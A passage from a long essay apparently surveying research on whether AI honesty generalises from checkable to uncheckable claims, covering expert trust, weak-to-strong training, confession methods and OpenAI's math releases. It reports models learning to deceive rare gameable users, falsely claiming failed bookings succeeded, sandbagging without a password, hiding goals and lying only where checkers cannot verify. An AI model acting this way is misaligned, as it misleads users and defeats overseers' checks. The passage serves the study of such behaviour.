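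Every lie in this game comes out at the end of the period. The senders decide when to lie based on what is at stake, so the tactic works even on fully verifiable claims. A system that followed it could pass any number of random, hidden or expert checks on unimportant questions. Catching it before it told a high-stakes lie would take tests that it believed had high stakes. Punishing a lie afterwards protects the checker only if the lie does less damage than the system's later work is worth.

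Suspicion can make honest advisers lie as well. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) describes an investor who fears that his adviser wants to sell him surplus stock. The adviser is honest and shares his interests, and her information is right 80% of the time. Suppose a dishonest adviser would always recommend the stock. If the investor thinks there is a 50% chance she is honest, her recommendation raises his estimate that the stock will do well from 50% to 60%. If he thinks there is a 90% chance, his estimate rises to about 75%. She therefore needs a good reputation for her later advice to have much effect, and she may lie to protect it.

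But recommending the stock always damages the adviser's reputation, even if the stock then does well, because dishonest advisers recommend it more often. An honest adviser may therefore call a good stock bad to have more influence later. Morris shows that if she cares enough about her later influence, her advice carries no information. Watching early advice can still help the investor, because it can discipline dishonest advisers and make them easier to identify. Similarly, if a developer treats one kind of answer as a sign of dishonesty, the system may learn to avoid that answer even when it is true.

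### Models that treat some users differently

The drivers and senders had an interest in cheating and worked out for themselves when to do it. Ordinary training can produce a similar pattern in a language model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapist to users tempted by things like drugs or theft. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a few "gameable" ones rewarded encouragement, and a short description of each user's background hinted at which kind they were.

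Even when only 2% of the users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while advising everyone else properly. It still did so when the descriptions didn't present these users as gullible. The two groups differed in which answers they rewarded, and the gameable users were not necessarily worse at checking facts. Training can therefore teach a model to pick up a rare cue about its audience and behave badly only when the cue is present. The experiment did not test whether a model would use cues about a user's ability to check in the same way, though a reward that depended on that ability would give it an incentive to.

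Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, showed no difference between this model and the original one. If the model encouraged every gameable user, a random sample of 200 of its conversations would have only a 1.8% chance of containing no example. A benchmark of any length would contain none if its users lacked the cue. Williams and colleagues point out that only the developer can run the sampling test, because it needs the kinds of input the model was trained on. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data.

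In another setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of them, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The filter had replaced a lie that users would eventually discover, when they found they had no ticket, with remarks that they could hardly prove were insincere.

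Developers often collect ratings from paid annotators as well as from users. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on annotators in general. It has more information when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because their messages reveal something about them. Memory features could give a chatbot the same kind of information about its users.

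The main model in these experiments had eight billion parameters and is now old and small, although the researchers also saw harmful behaviour increase in other models with up to 27 billion. The users were simulated, but Williams and colleagues consider the simulated feedback plausible for at least a small minority of real users, which is all the 2% result requires.

### Describing a stricter checker

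If a model adapts to its checker, a developer could try to improve the model's answers by describing a better checker. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a task where it had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Its reward depended on a number s, representing how easily the imagined checker could be swayed towards agreeing with the user.

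| The user's answer is | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or s, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Agreeing with a wrong answer earns more reward than correcting it when s is above 1, and less when s is below 1. If all values in the range are equally likely, a model without information about s gets an average reward of 1 for either response to a wrong answer, so the reward doesn't favor correcting the user.

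During training, Harris and colleagues told one group of models how suggestible the checker was in each case. Afterwards they described a checker with a suggestibility of 0%, stricter than any in training. False agreement with users averaged 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions, and accuracy rose from about 52% to 74%. Models trained with shuffled descriptions, which didn't match the reward, did no better than those trained without any. When the researchers described more lenient checkers, the models that had received accurate descriptions again agreed with wrong answers more often.

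Of nine training runs that differed only in their random starting point, six produced models that followed the description, and three produced models that kept agreeing with users much as they had before training. The standard deviation of the false-agreement rate was 15.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the average.

In a second experiment, the models learned from articles written from four political viewpoints, each labelled with its slant. When asked to write for an "unbiased" editor, these models produced even-handed articles about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for models trained without labels. The original model, which had never seen the slanted articles, reached 82%, though it also refused more often. The labels therefore undid part of the damage from biased training. An AI model closely related to the one that wrote the training articles judged the results, and Harris and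 colleagues treat them only as evidence of the effect's direction.

In these experiments, the models learned to be more accurate for a strict checker and less accurate for a lenient one, which is the skill a selectively honest system needs. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to make a model perform well under weak oversight while leaving hidden failures in place. But the same skill lets a developer ask for the answers that a much better checker would accept. In principle, even a human simulator, a reporter that has learned to say whatever the described checker would conclude, might tell the truth when given a description of a checker who misses nothing.

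That hope depends on the model treating the description as it did in training, where the description matched the reward. In deployment, the developer would be describing a checker that doesn't exist, and a capable model might work this out and respond to the real checker instead. The developer also needs to know whether the training worked. Harris and colleagues could tell their six successful runs from the three failures because they knew the correct sums. For claims nobody can settle, a developer would have to judge each run by its results on easier claims and assume those results generalize.

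### Claims that no surprise can reach

Unexpected checks work on claims near the boundary, where the system can misjudge what a checker knows. Other claims are clearly impossible to check, such as what Julius Caesar had for breakfast on the day he died. A forecast can seem just as uncheckable, but later events may settle it. A system that lies only about claims like the one about Caesar never mistakes a checkable claim for an uncheckable one, so m is zero and the ceiling is 5/7 again, whatever the checker does. Extra checks near the boundary still show that the system is honest about harder-to-check claims than the checker would otherwise know.

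A human simulator doesn't need to tell which claims will be checked, because it gives the checker's conclusion on every question. Random and hidden checks by the same checker can't expose it, because that checker would agree with its mistakes, but a stronger checker can. In the vault example, suppose the developers had secretly put a scale under the diamond, and the reporter had learned only from people who watched the camera. If a thief left a fake that looked identical but had the wrong weight, a human simulator would still say the diamond was there. If ordinary observers are wrong about 10% of the cases that the stronger checker settles, 22 correct answers in a row cut the odds that the reporter is a human simulator to about a tenth of what they were.

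The developers can use the scale this way only if they keep it out of training, since the reporter may otherwise learn to imitate people who can read it. Even then, the scale would not detect a fake of the right weight.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) showed in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that researchers can deliberately build a model that fails mainly where its overseer would also fail. Their result doesn't establish how often ordinary training produces such a model.

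## Experiments on whether honesty carries over from checkable to uncheckable claims

Researchers can study how often ordinary training makes a model selectively honest by training it to answer some kinds of questions honestly, then scoring its answers to kinds left out of training. Christiano proposed such an experiment in July 2021 in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, which also contains the four tiers of questions described earlier. He had no results and invited others to run the experiment.

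### Questions about the tone of a French sentence

Christiano's example is a language model that has read large amounts of English and French but few translations between them. A developer wants it to answer questions in English about French sentences. Some questions are about grammar, some ask what a word such as "défendre" means in a given sentence, and some are about tone, for example whether the writer is angry or sad. The developer's staff speak no French, so they check answers about grammar in a textbook and answers about meaning in a dictionary, but they can't check answers about tone. They train the model to be accurate on grammar and meaning, then ask it about tone.

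| | Grammar | Meaning | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses this knowledge to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It gives plausible answers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if trained to |
| It gives accurate answers | Yes | Yes | ? |

The top row separates a model that lacks information about the tone from one that has it but doesn't report it. An angry letter continues differently from a sad one, so a model that predicts French text well must use tone to some extent. Missing information is therefore a poor explanation for wrong answers about tone. The model might still be unable to describe in English what it uses to predict French, which is one reason for the middle row. Rewards for plausible answers show the model what a description of tone looks like. The errors that remain after this training come mostly from how the model chooses among answers that would all satisfy its trainers.

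Unlike the imaginary developer, the researchers have bilingual speakers who can score the answers about tone. Christiano advises them to pick one subject and compare a model trained on it with a model trained only on the others. He advises against comparing accuracy on tone with accuracy on grammar, because one subject may be harder. They could also split the training and test data differently, for instance by training on German and Spanish and testing on French, or by training on sentences for schoolchildren and testing on sentences for college students.

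Christiano guessed that training on two subjects would not be enough to produce accurate answers on the third. He thought success much more likely if the developer also rewarded plausible answers on the third subject, but still put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%. A sceptic who replied to the post put the chance of a negative result above 80%. Their estimates differ partly because they would count different results as success. The sceptic expected only some honesty to carry over, and Christiano agreed that a method meant to work for ever more capable systems would need to produce answers that reflect everything the system knows.

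Christiano also did not expect a model like GPT-3 to have learned to tell people what they want to hear. He thought it was more likely to fail for ordinary reasons, such as learning a rule that works only for grammar. A good result on such a model would therefore remove the ordinary reasons for pessimism and leave the human simulator as the main one.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers have since run many similar experiments, though most measure accuracy and take it as a sign of honesty. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) trained models to estimate whether they knew the answer to a question, partly to learn how honesty generalises from easy questions to hard ones. The estimates carried over to new subjects to some degree but became less well calibrated, so a stated chance of 70% no longer matched being right about 70% of the time.

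Hard questions pose a practical problem because people label them badly. On some specialised physics problems, even people with doctorates make errors as much as 40% of the time. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested whether a model can do without such labels. They gave Llama-2, a model with 70 billion parameters, eight or ten solved examples in its prompt and tested it on hard questions in science, mathematics and general knowledge. Sometimes the examples were easy and sometimes they were as hard as the test. They measured

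supervision gap recovered = (accuracy with easy examples − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with hard examples − accuracy with none)

where every accuracy is for the hard test questions. A value of 100% means that easy examples help as much as hard ones. Across six ways of judging difficulty, including school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, the model recovered between 70% and 100%. On college-level science and mathematics, high-school examples worked as well as college ones. The benefit shrank when the examples were much easier than the test. Eighth-grade science questions recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and third-grade questions recovered 57%.

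With another training method, easy examples gave better results on hard questions than hard examples did once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the model to draw on an internal sense of what is true, which would be the same for easy and hard questions. If so, the result would be encouraging for honest reporting. But a model that predicts what a well-informed person would say would do equally well, since well-informed people know the answers to college exam questions. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the test questions were in the models' training data.

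### A weak teacher and a strong pupil

Unlike that experiment, which used correct labels, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used labels with the kinds of mistakes a less capable checker would make. The team, at OpenAI, trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison, it also trained the larger model on true labels. For example, if the small model is right 60% of the time, and the large model is right 90% of the time when trained on true labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the large model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%.

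| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | About half when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes above 40% when teacher and pupil were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

The pupils nearly always did better than their teachers, which a pure imitator could not do. But the two measures of recovery have different baselines. Suppose the large model in the example already got 75% right with no labels. Burns and colleagues' measure would still give a recovery of half the gap, while Hase and colleagues' would give zero, because the labels had added nothing. Hase and colleagues chose their baseline because their large model, without any training, easily beat small models that had been trained.

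Burns and colleagues also looked for the equivalent of human simulators, pupils that predict their teacher's labels. A pupil that was always right would agree with the teacher as often as the teacher was right. The pupils agreed more often than that, so they were copying some of the teacher's mistakes. On the language benchmarks and on chatbot preferences, when the teacher was much weaker, pupils often improved at the start of training and then got worse as they learned the mistakes. This fits the theorem about learnable mistakes discussed earlier. With unlimited data, a pupil trained only to match the labels would match them perfectly and do no better than its teacher.

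The pupils copied less than one might expect, however, and larger pupils copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones. Copying fell further when training included a term that rewarded a pupil for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. On the language benchmarks, this term raised the share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and the largest pupil. It helped less, or did harm, when teacher and pupil were close in size.

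There are two reasons to expect worse results when people are the teachers. Burns and colleagues note that a large model probably gains little from predicting a smaller model's errors in detail, but future models will probably be very good at predicting human errors. A human simulator would then be easier to learn than a simulator of GPT-2. They also note that the models had already read text by people who could do these tasks well.

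### Good scores for the wrong reason

*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models on a larger set of 69 *distribution shifts*, pairs of datasets in which a model trains on one and is tested on the other. The models had to pick the better of two answers. A reward model based on LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter language model, did surprisingly well on shifts that looked extreme. After learning to judge answers to Python programming problems, it picked the better answer to questions about American history 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also generalized from easy visual-logic puzzles to much harder ones.

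The researchers then wrote examples to find out what the reward models had learned. In a simplified version of one, a prompt asks for an animal that barks, written without capitals, although capitals would earn $100. Reward models often failed on prompts like this by preferring the answer in capitals. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for an inaccurate one, and they shared common human misconceptions. Their good scores on the extreme shifts evidently didn't come from learning to judge whether an answer follows the instruction.

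In tests by Clymer and colleagues, the trained reward model picked the right answer 66% of the time and the answer to which the original language model gave a higher probability 70% of the time, so a preference for likely answers describes its behaviour better than a preference for right ones. Good answers are usually also the more likely ones, so a model with either preference would score well on most tests. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but no better on the examples written to expose this preference. This is some evidence against the hope that more capable models will fix the problem by themselves, though the models differed in size by only a factor of ten.

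These results are a reason to be cautious about treating Hase and colleagues' numbers as evidence of honesty. Researchers can't distinguish the wrong policy from the right one using a test set on which both give the same answers, however far that set lies from the training data. They have to know what the wrong policy might be and write examples on which it would fail.

### Honesty training on unrelated subjects

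More recent experiments start with models that say false things they seem to know are false. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, assembled five such cases at Anthropic and tried to make the models honest. They could train the models on anything except labels from those cases, a restriction that stands in for a developer's inability to check some claims.

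| Setting | What the model does | Result after the best treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Answers a multiple-choice question correctly, but gets it wrong when the user states a harmful aim | Close to or above 80% honest |
| Secret instruction | Obeys an encrypted instruction, then denies knowing of any | Close to or above 80% honest |
| Role play under pressure | Denies a fact because its role calls for it, as in the MASK benchmark | Close to or above 80% honest |
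| Password | Solves maths problems badly unless the prompt contains a password | Recovers 58% of the performance with the password |
| Hidden goal | Hides that it was trained to exploit flaws in reward models | Clearly the least progress |

The secret instruction is the clearest example of a model having information that a checker lacks. One instruction in the experiment read "mkxtm xtva fhfxgm ebdx abza wktft", which is English with every letter moved 19 places along the alphabet. The model could obey such instructions, so it could read them, but an overseer who didn't know the code couldn't tell that its denials were false.

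Wang and colleagues wrote about 10,000 prompts that push a model to deceive, such as one telling a car mechanic's assistant to play down dangerous brake faults. They trained models to answer honestly when a user asked about these instructions, or to admit a lie they had just told. The average share of honest answers across the five settings rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% with an added prompt asking for honesty. Training on code, ordinary instructions or web text had a clearly smaller effect, so the gain didn't come simply from further training making the models forget how to lie.

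To tell lies from mistakes, the researchers used the same kind of comparison as the MASK benchmark. In the harmful-request and password settings, for example, they counted a question only if the model got it right at least 75% of the time under neutral conditions. This tests honesty better than measuring accuracy alone. The same comparison appears in Christiano's grid, which has proof of knowledge in one row and honest reporting in the other.

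The average combines very different results. Some of the training data closely resembles the role-play setting, so honesty there required little generalization. In the hidden-goal setting, honesty training led to honest answers 36% of the time, compared with 10% for prompting alone, and Wang and colleagues aren't sure how much the model knows about its own goal. The lies were also fairly easy to expose. When the researchers showed models their own statements in a separate conversation and asked which were false, a lie got a higher suspicion score than a true statement 82% of the time, and 88% after honesty training. However, the researchers had trained some of the models to lie but not to defend their lies elsewhere, and a system with a reason to deceive might also defend its lies.

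In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that already gave false answers, so they did not have to induce the lies themselves. The models' Chinese developers had trained them not to discuss politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The two Qwen3 models they studied often made false statements about these subjects but occasionally answered correctly, which shows that they had the information. The researchers kept 90 questions that one of the models had answered badly, and collected over 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model.

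Training the censored models on honest answers about unrelated subjects made them more truthful. Putting honest answers to other questions in the prompt also worked well, as did dropping the usual chat format and having the model continue a piece of text. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none removed all the false statements.

Because the developers trained these models for their own purposes, the result is better evidence about real systems than a lie that researchers put into a model. It is weaker evidence about selective honesty, because the models' false statements depend on the subject rather than on whether the reader can check them, and anyone with access to uncensored sources can look up the facts.

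Reading a model's internal activations has had mixed results. Wang and colleagues dropped linear probes for truth after the probes did poorly in two settings, while Casademunt and colleagues found that probes trained on unrelated statements detected falsehoods about as well as asking the model did. Clymer and colleagues tested such methods on 15 of their hardest distribution shifts, and the best one performed close to chance or worse on six.

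### Paying a model to confess

Wang and colleagues trained on examples of honest answers. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) instead describes a method that changes what the reward depends on. A model first answers the user and then, on request, writes a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated in its answer is not penalized for admitting it.

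In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote the numbers 12 and 18 after its sentences, although they weren't those lengths, and then reported in its confession that it hadn't met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases. This figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in 44% of cases, it hid one violation in ten, but if it did so in only 8.8%, it hid half of them.

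A more telling experiment used a checker that the model being trained could fool. OpenAI had a weak model score both the answers and the confessions. The weak model's scores for the answers rose while a stronger evaluator's scores fell, so the trained model had learned to cheat. But it also confessed more often during training, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure. OpenAI thinks that a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that will satisfy the judge. This explanation matches Christiano's hope that honesty might be the easiest policy to learn, in a setting where researchers could test it.

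Nearly all the failures to confess occurred when the model had misunderstood an instruction or hadn't noticed its mistake. That is encouraging, though it comes from the developer's own account of a small experiment. The figure for admitted failures also covers only answers that did break an instruction, so on its own it can't distinguish a model that confesses accurately from one that confesses to everything. And the judge could in principle check each confession against the answer in front of it. A system that reports on something its judge can't see, such as what happened to the diamond behind a false screen, might be able to defend an invented story much more easily.

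### Someone always knows the answer

Every experiment so far depends on somebody knowing the truth. Bilingual speakers can judge tone, exam boards publish answers to college physics questions, and Wang and colleagues wrote the secret instructions that their models denied. The experiments therefore measure whether honesty carries over from claims that one checker can verify to claims that only a better checker can. Applying the results to claims that nobody can verify requires assuming that honesty carries over to those claims in a similar way. Hase and colleagues say that their results may not hold where almost no amount of human effort gives reliable labels, as with unsolved scientific questions.

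One result shows how much a developer can lose without true labels. On the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues could recover about 15 percentage points more of the gap by stopping training when the pupil was most accurate, before it had learned too many of the teacher's mistakes. They needed the true labels to find that point. Stopping when the pupil best matched the teacher's labels was about 10 points worse.

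The same difficulty affects the choice of training method. Some people in the field expect that training on an ever wider range of verifiable tasks will eventually produce good behaviour on unverifiable ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that a developer who uses an easy task as a stand-in for a hard one can trust the easy task no more than the evaluations used to choose it. If a developer tries 20 ways of training honesty and keeps the one with the best score on checkable claims, that method may be the best at teaching honesty or the best at teaching a model to satisfy the evaluation.

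The limited evidence on distance suggests that transfer weakens as the gap between training and test examples grows. Third-grade examples helped Hase and colleagues' model less than eighth-grade ones. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found a similar pattern when training a model to misbehave on one task made it misbehave on others. On synthetic tasks, the misbehaviour spread much more from tasks the model had learned well than from tasks it had learned poorly. The difference shrank but remained after the researchers allowed for how strongly the model had learned the misbehaviour in the first place. Honesty learned on a subject where the model is unreliable may likewise not spread far, but this is only a guess because the study didn't test honesty.

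The experiments also leave out a pressure in real training to give pleasing answers to uncheckable questions. Training a chatbot on human ratings rewards such answers, as it did with Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, gave their models no reward of any kind for answers in the five settings while training them to be honest. Christiano's design would apply some of the same pressure, because it rewards plausible answers about tone. Of the experiments above, the weak-to-strong training and the confession experiment with a fooled judge come closest to including this pressure, and both showed more honesty than pure imitation would have produced.

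### Honest answers that people have already written

Christiano's biggest concern about his experiment was that people have written many honest explanations of French sentences and few convincing false ones. A model may give honest answers about tone because it has read such explanations, in which case the effect would disappear for claims that no human understands, because nobody has written anything true about them. Burns and colleagues list the same problem among the weaknesses of their study. How much people have written about a subject can't fully explain the results, though. It could help explain the weak results on chess, if people have written less about good moves than about grammar or ethics, but the models did even worse at predicting which answers people prefer.

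The secret instructions partly address this concern. The model could not have learned what its own encrypted instruction said from any text it had read, and it still reported the instruction in most cases after honesty training. But the cipher was simple and of a kind that people have described many times, and the decoded message was ordinary English. A system would find it much harder to translate knowledge that no human had a word for.

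Clymer and colleagues defend experiments on simulated boundaries by comparing them to wind tunnels. Conditions in a wind tunnel only resemble flight, but a part that fails there will probably fail in the air. Good results in many different tunnels are stronger evidence than good results in one. Clymer and colleagues also found that the pattern of successes and failures in a 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.90 with the pattern in a 30-billion-parameter model, so researchers may learn something about larger models before anyone builds them.

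The earlier calculation, which started at 50% for a system that is honest throughout and 20% for one that is selectively honest, can show how much such a record would help. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 of the 20 points belong to systems that say what their trainers would conclude, and 5 to systems that say what the best-informed human expert would conclude. Experts who know more than the trainers can rule out the systems that copy the trainers, which raises the maximum probability of honesty from 71% to 50/55, or 91%. Testing at more boundaries of this sort then adds almost nothing, because a system that copies the best expert passes every test.

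So the record weakens the objection, but how much depends on how likely training on ordinary people's answers is to produce a system that imitates experts. It would be strange for a model to learn to imitate experts without text they had written, but with that text it could easily learn to do this instead of reporting the truth. Clymer and colleagues concede that a model could do well on all their tasks by imitating human judgement.

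A better test would use a subject that models know better than people do but have read little about. Christiano suggests a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft and learns to explain what is happening, with no text about the game in its training. Clymer and colleagues suggest next-word prediction, at which language models already beat people. Researchers could check the model's answers against the game or the text itself, and so catch a model that says only what an expert would have concluded.

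## Claims beyond human expertise and claims about a system's own states

Researchers can check a model's answers about StarCraft against the game. Someone who consults a doctor or an engineer can usually check only some of the expert's claims, but still extends trust from those to the rest. This can be reasonable, partly because others in the field could expose a bad expert. An AI system that surpassed every expert would have no human peers to do this. It may also never be possible to check what a system reports about its own experiences.

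### How a novice judges an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a layperson, such as a juror, who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert herself. He calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the experts' field and she can't verify it, and *exoteric* if she can. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so she usually has to judge the speaker instead of the argument. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use.

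| Evidence | How a juror could use it | What remains if the speaker knows more than anyone |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't | Little, unless a rival of equal ability raises the objections |
| Agreement from other experts | Count the experts on each side | Little, since only similar systems know enough to agree, and they may share errors |
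| Appraisals and credentials | Ask who trained and certified each expert | Little, since examiners can certify only what they know |
| Interests and biases | Discount an expert who profits from one answer | Most of it |
| Past track record | Look up earlier claims that anyone can now judge | Most of it, for claims that become checkable |

Goldman thinks a speaker who rebuts every objection probably knows more than a rival who can't, even if a listener can't judge the rebuttals. He distrusts quickness and polish, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can have both without knowing more. Training for human approval gave Wen and colleagues' models a similar polish, which made their wrong answers more convincing. When a system has no rival, nobody raises the hard objections, which is one motive for research on debate between models.

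Counting experts helps only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. If two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim H, their agreement multiplies the odds of H by

[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

Suppose X believes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. X's belief in a claim then multiplies the odds that it is true by 4.5. If Y is equally reliable and judges the claim independently, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, for a combined factor of about 20. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

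Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions isn't true in general, though he agrees that deciding by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea. People may show some judgement in choosing whom to follow. Copies of one model make no such choice, so a thousand of them provide about as much evidence as one. Models from different companies may provide only a little more if they learned from much the same text.

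Evidence about interests holds up better because it requires no knowledge of the field. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. For an AI system, the corresponding evidence is what its training rewarded. Users of Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant would have had good reason to be cautious if they had known it was rewarded for immediate satisfaction. But this kind of evidence mostly lowers trust, since failing to find a bias is only weak evidence of honesty.

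### Claims that later events settle

Goldman thinks that past track records may be a novice's best evidence about experts. Novices need experts because they can't judge the claims themselves, but they can sometimes check a claim later. This is possible because a statement is esoteric only for a particular person at a particular time. In Goldman's example, an ordinary person in the year 2000 could only guess whether people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone on the street there will know on the day. If someone repeatedly makes such predictions and turns out to be right, novices can infer that she has a special way of knowing, even if they have no idea how it works.

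Repairs and cures can also provide this evidence. A patient who can't tell in advance which medicine will help can often tell afterwards that one did. Goldman adds that such questions have so many possible answers that a correct one is unlikely to be luck. Picking the one effective medicine out of 10,000 by chance is about as unlikely as guessing 13 yes-or-no questions correctly in a row.

Checking forecasts against later events can also expose a system that only imitates the best human expert, which an expert grading its answers could not detect. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) imagines someone asking such a human simulator for a superintelligent insight and being told that his outgroup causes all problems. A run of correct forecasts that no expert could have made would rule out a human simulator, or any other system that only repeats human opinion.

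A record of successful forecasts would not rule out a system that predicts what people will eventually conclude. That system and an honest one would give the same answer about whether an eclipse will happen, since everyone will see the result. They would give different answers about a diamond that a thief has replaced with a perfect fake, if nobody ever finds out. The record is therefore good evidence of honesty on other claims whose truth people will eventually learn, but much weaker evidence of honesty on claims whose truth they won't.

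Events often settle only part of what an expert said. If a car starts after a repair, the driver knows that the repair worked, but not that the mechanic explained the fault correctly. Patients might see within weeks that a drug designed by an AI system works, but testing the system's claim that the drug is harmless would take decades, and they have to decide now whether to take it.

Goldman extends trust from experts with good records to the people they train. Extending trust from one model to its successor may not be justified, because further training can change a model's behaviour without changing its test scores, as it did with Williams and colleagues' simulated therapist. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions the whole approach, arguing that assessing experts' reliability won't dependably give novices better-justified judgements. Goldman concedes that a juror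 can't look up the witnesses' records.

### Proofs with and without a computer's check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Many have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI warned that some of those without a Lean version could contain errors. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

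The Lean proofs are strong evidence of the model's ability because readers can check them without trusting the model. If half of the results are verified, at least half are probably correct, which is far more than a reader who knew nothing about the model would have expected. So the proofs should raise that reader's trust in the other manuscripts.

They don't show, however, that the other manuscripts are as reliable. A wrong proof can't pass the check, so if a team tries to formalise every manuscript, all the wrong ones end up among those without a Lean proof. Let c be the share of manuscripts that are correct and f the share of correct ones that the team manages to formalise. Then

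share correct among the rest = c(1 − f) / (1 − cf)

If 80% of the manuscripts are correct, this gives:

| Correct manuscripts that the team can formalise | Manuscripts with a Lean proof | Correct among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 76% |
| 60% | 48% | 62% |
| 90% | 72% | 29% |

The more skilled the team, the more a missing Lean proof counts against a manuscript. If the team had instead picked manuscripts at random and succeeded with nearly all of them, the ones it never tried would be about as reliable as the ones it tried. A reader therefore needs to know how many manuscripts OpenAI tried to formalise, how it chose them, and why attempts failed. Failure is a bad sign if the proof had a gap, but means little if Lean's library lacked the definitions for that field.

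OpenAI also chose which results to publish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* describes the manuscripts as the results the company judged significant enough. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and produced convincing but false solutions to 2% of the other 3,700. That would add 74 false results to the 300 true ones, for a total close to the 372 families in the release, and a fifth of the total would be false. When true solutions are rare, false ones can make up a large share of the collection even if the model seldom produces them. To estimate that share, a reader would have to know how many false solutions OpenAI's review caught and how many it missed.

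In August, OpenAI had released less but verified more in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean code for all ten results contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. The October release gives the number of attempts but, according to International Business Times, not the prompts.

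Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it trained the model. If training rewarded Lean proofs in fields where Lean has a good library, and rewarded a grader's approval in other fields, the model would have learned to be correct in some fields and convincing in others. The formalised manuscripts would then come mostly from the fields where training rewarded correctness.

People still need to check a result that has a complete Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* notes that independent mathematicians have to assess a result's assumptions and significance. Lean confirms that a conclusion follows from a formal statement's assumptions, but a person must check that the statement matches the paper's claim. For example, a theorem about whole numbers greater than 4 and less than 3 is easy to prove because there are no such numbers. Lean also doesn't check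 whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

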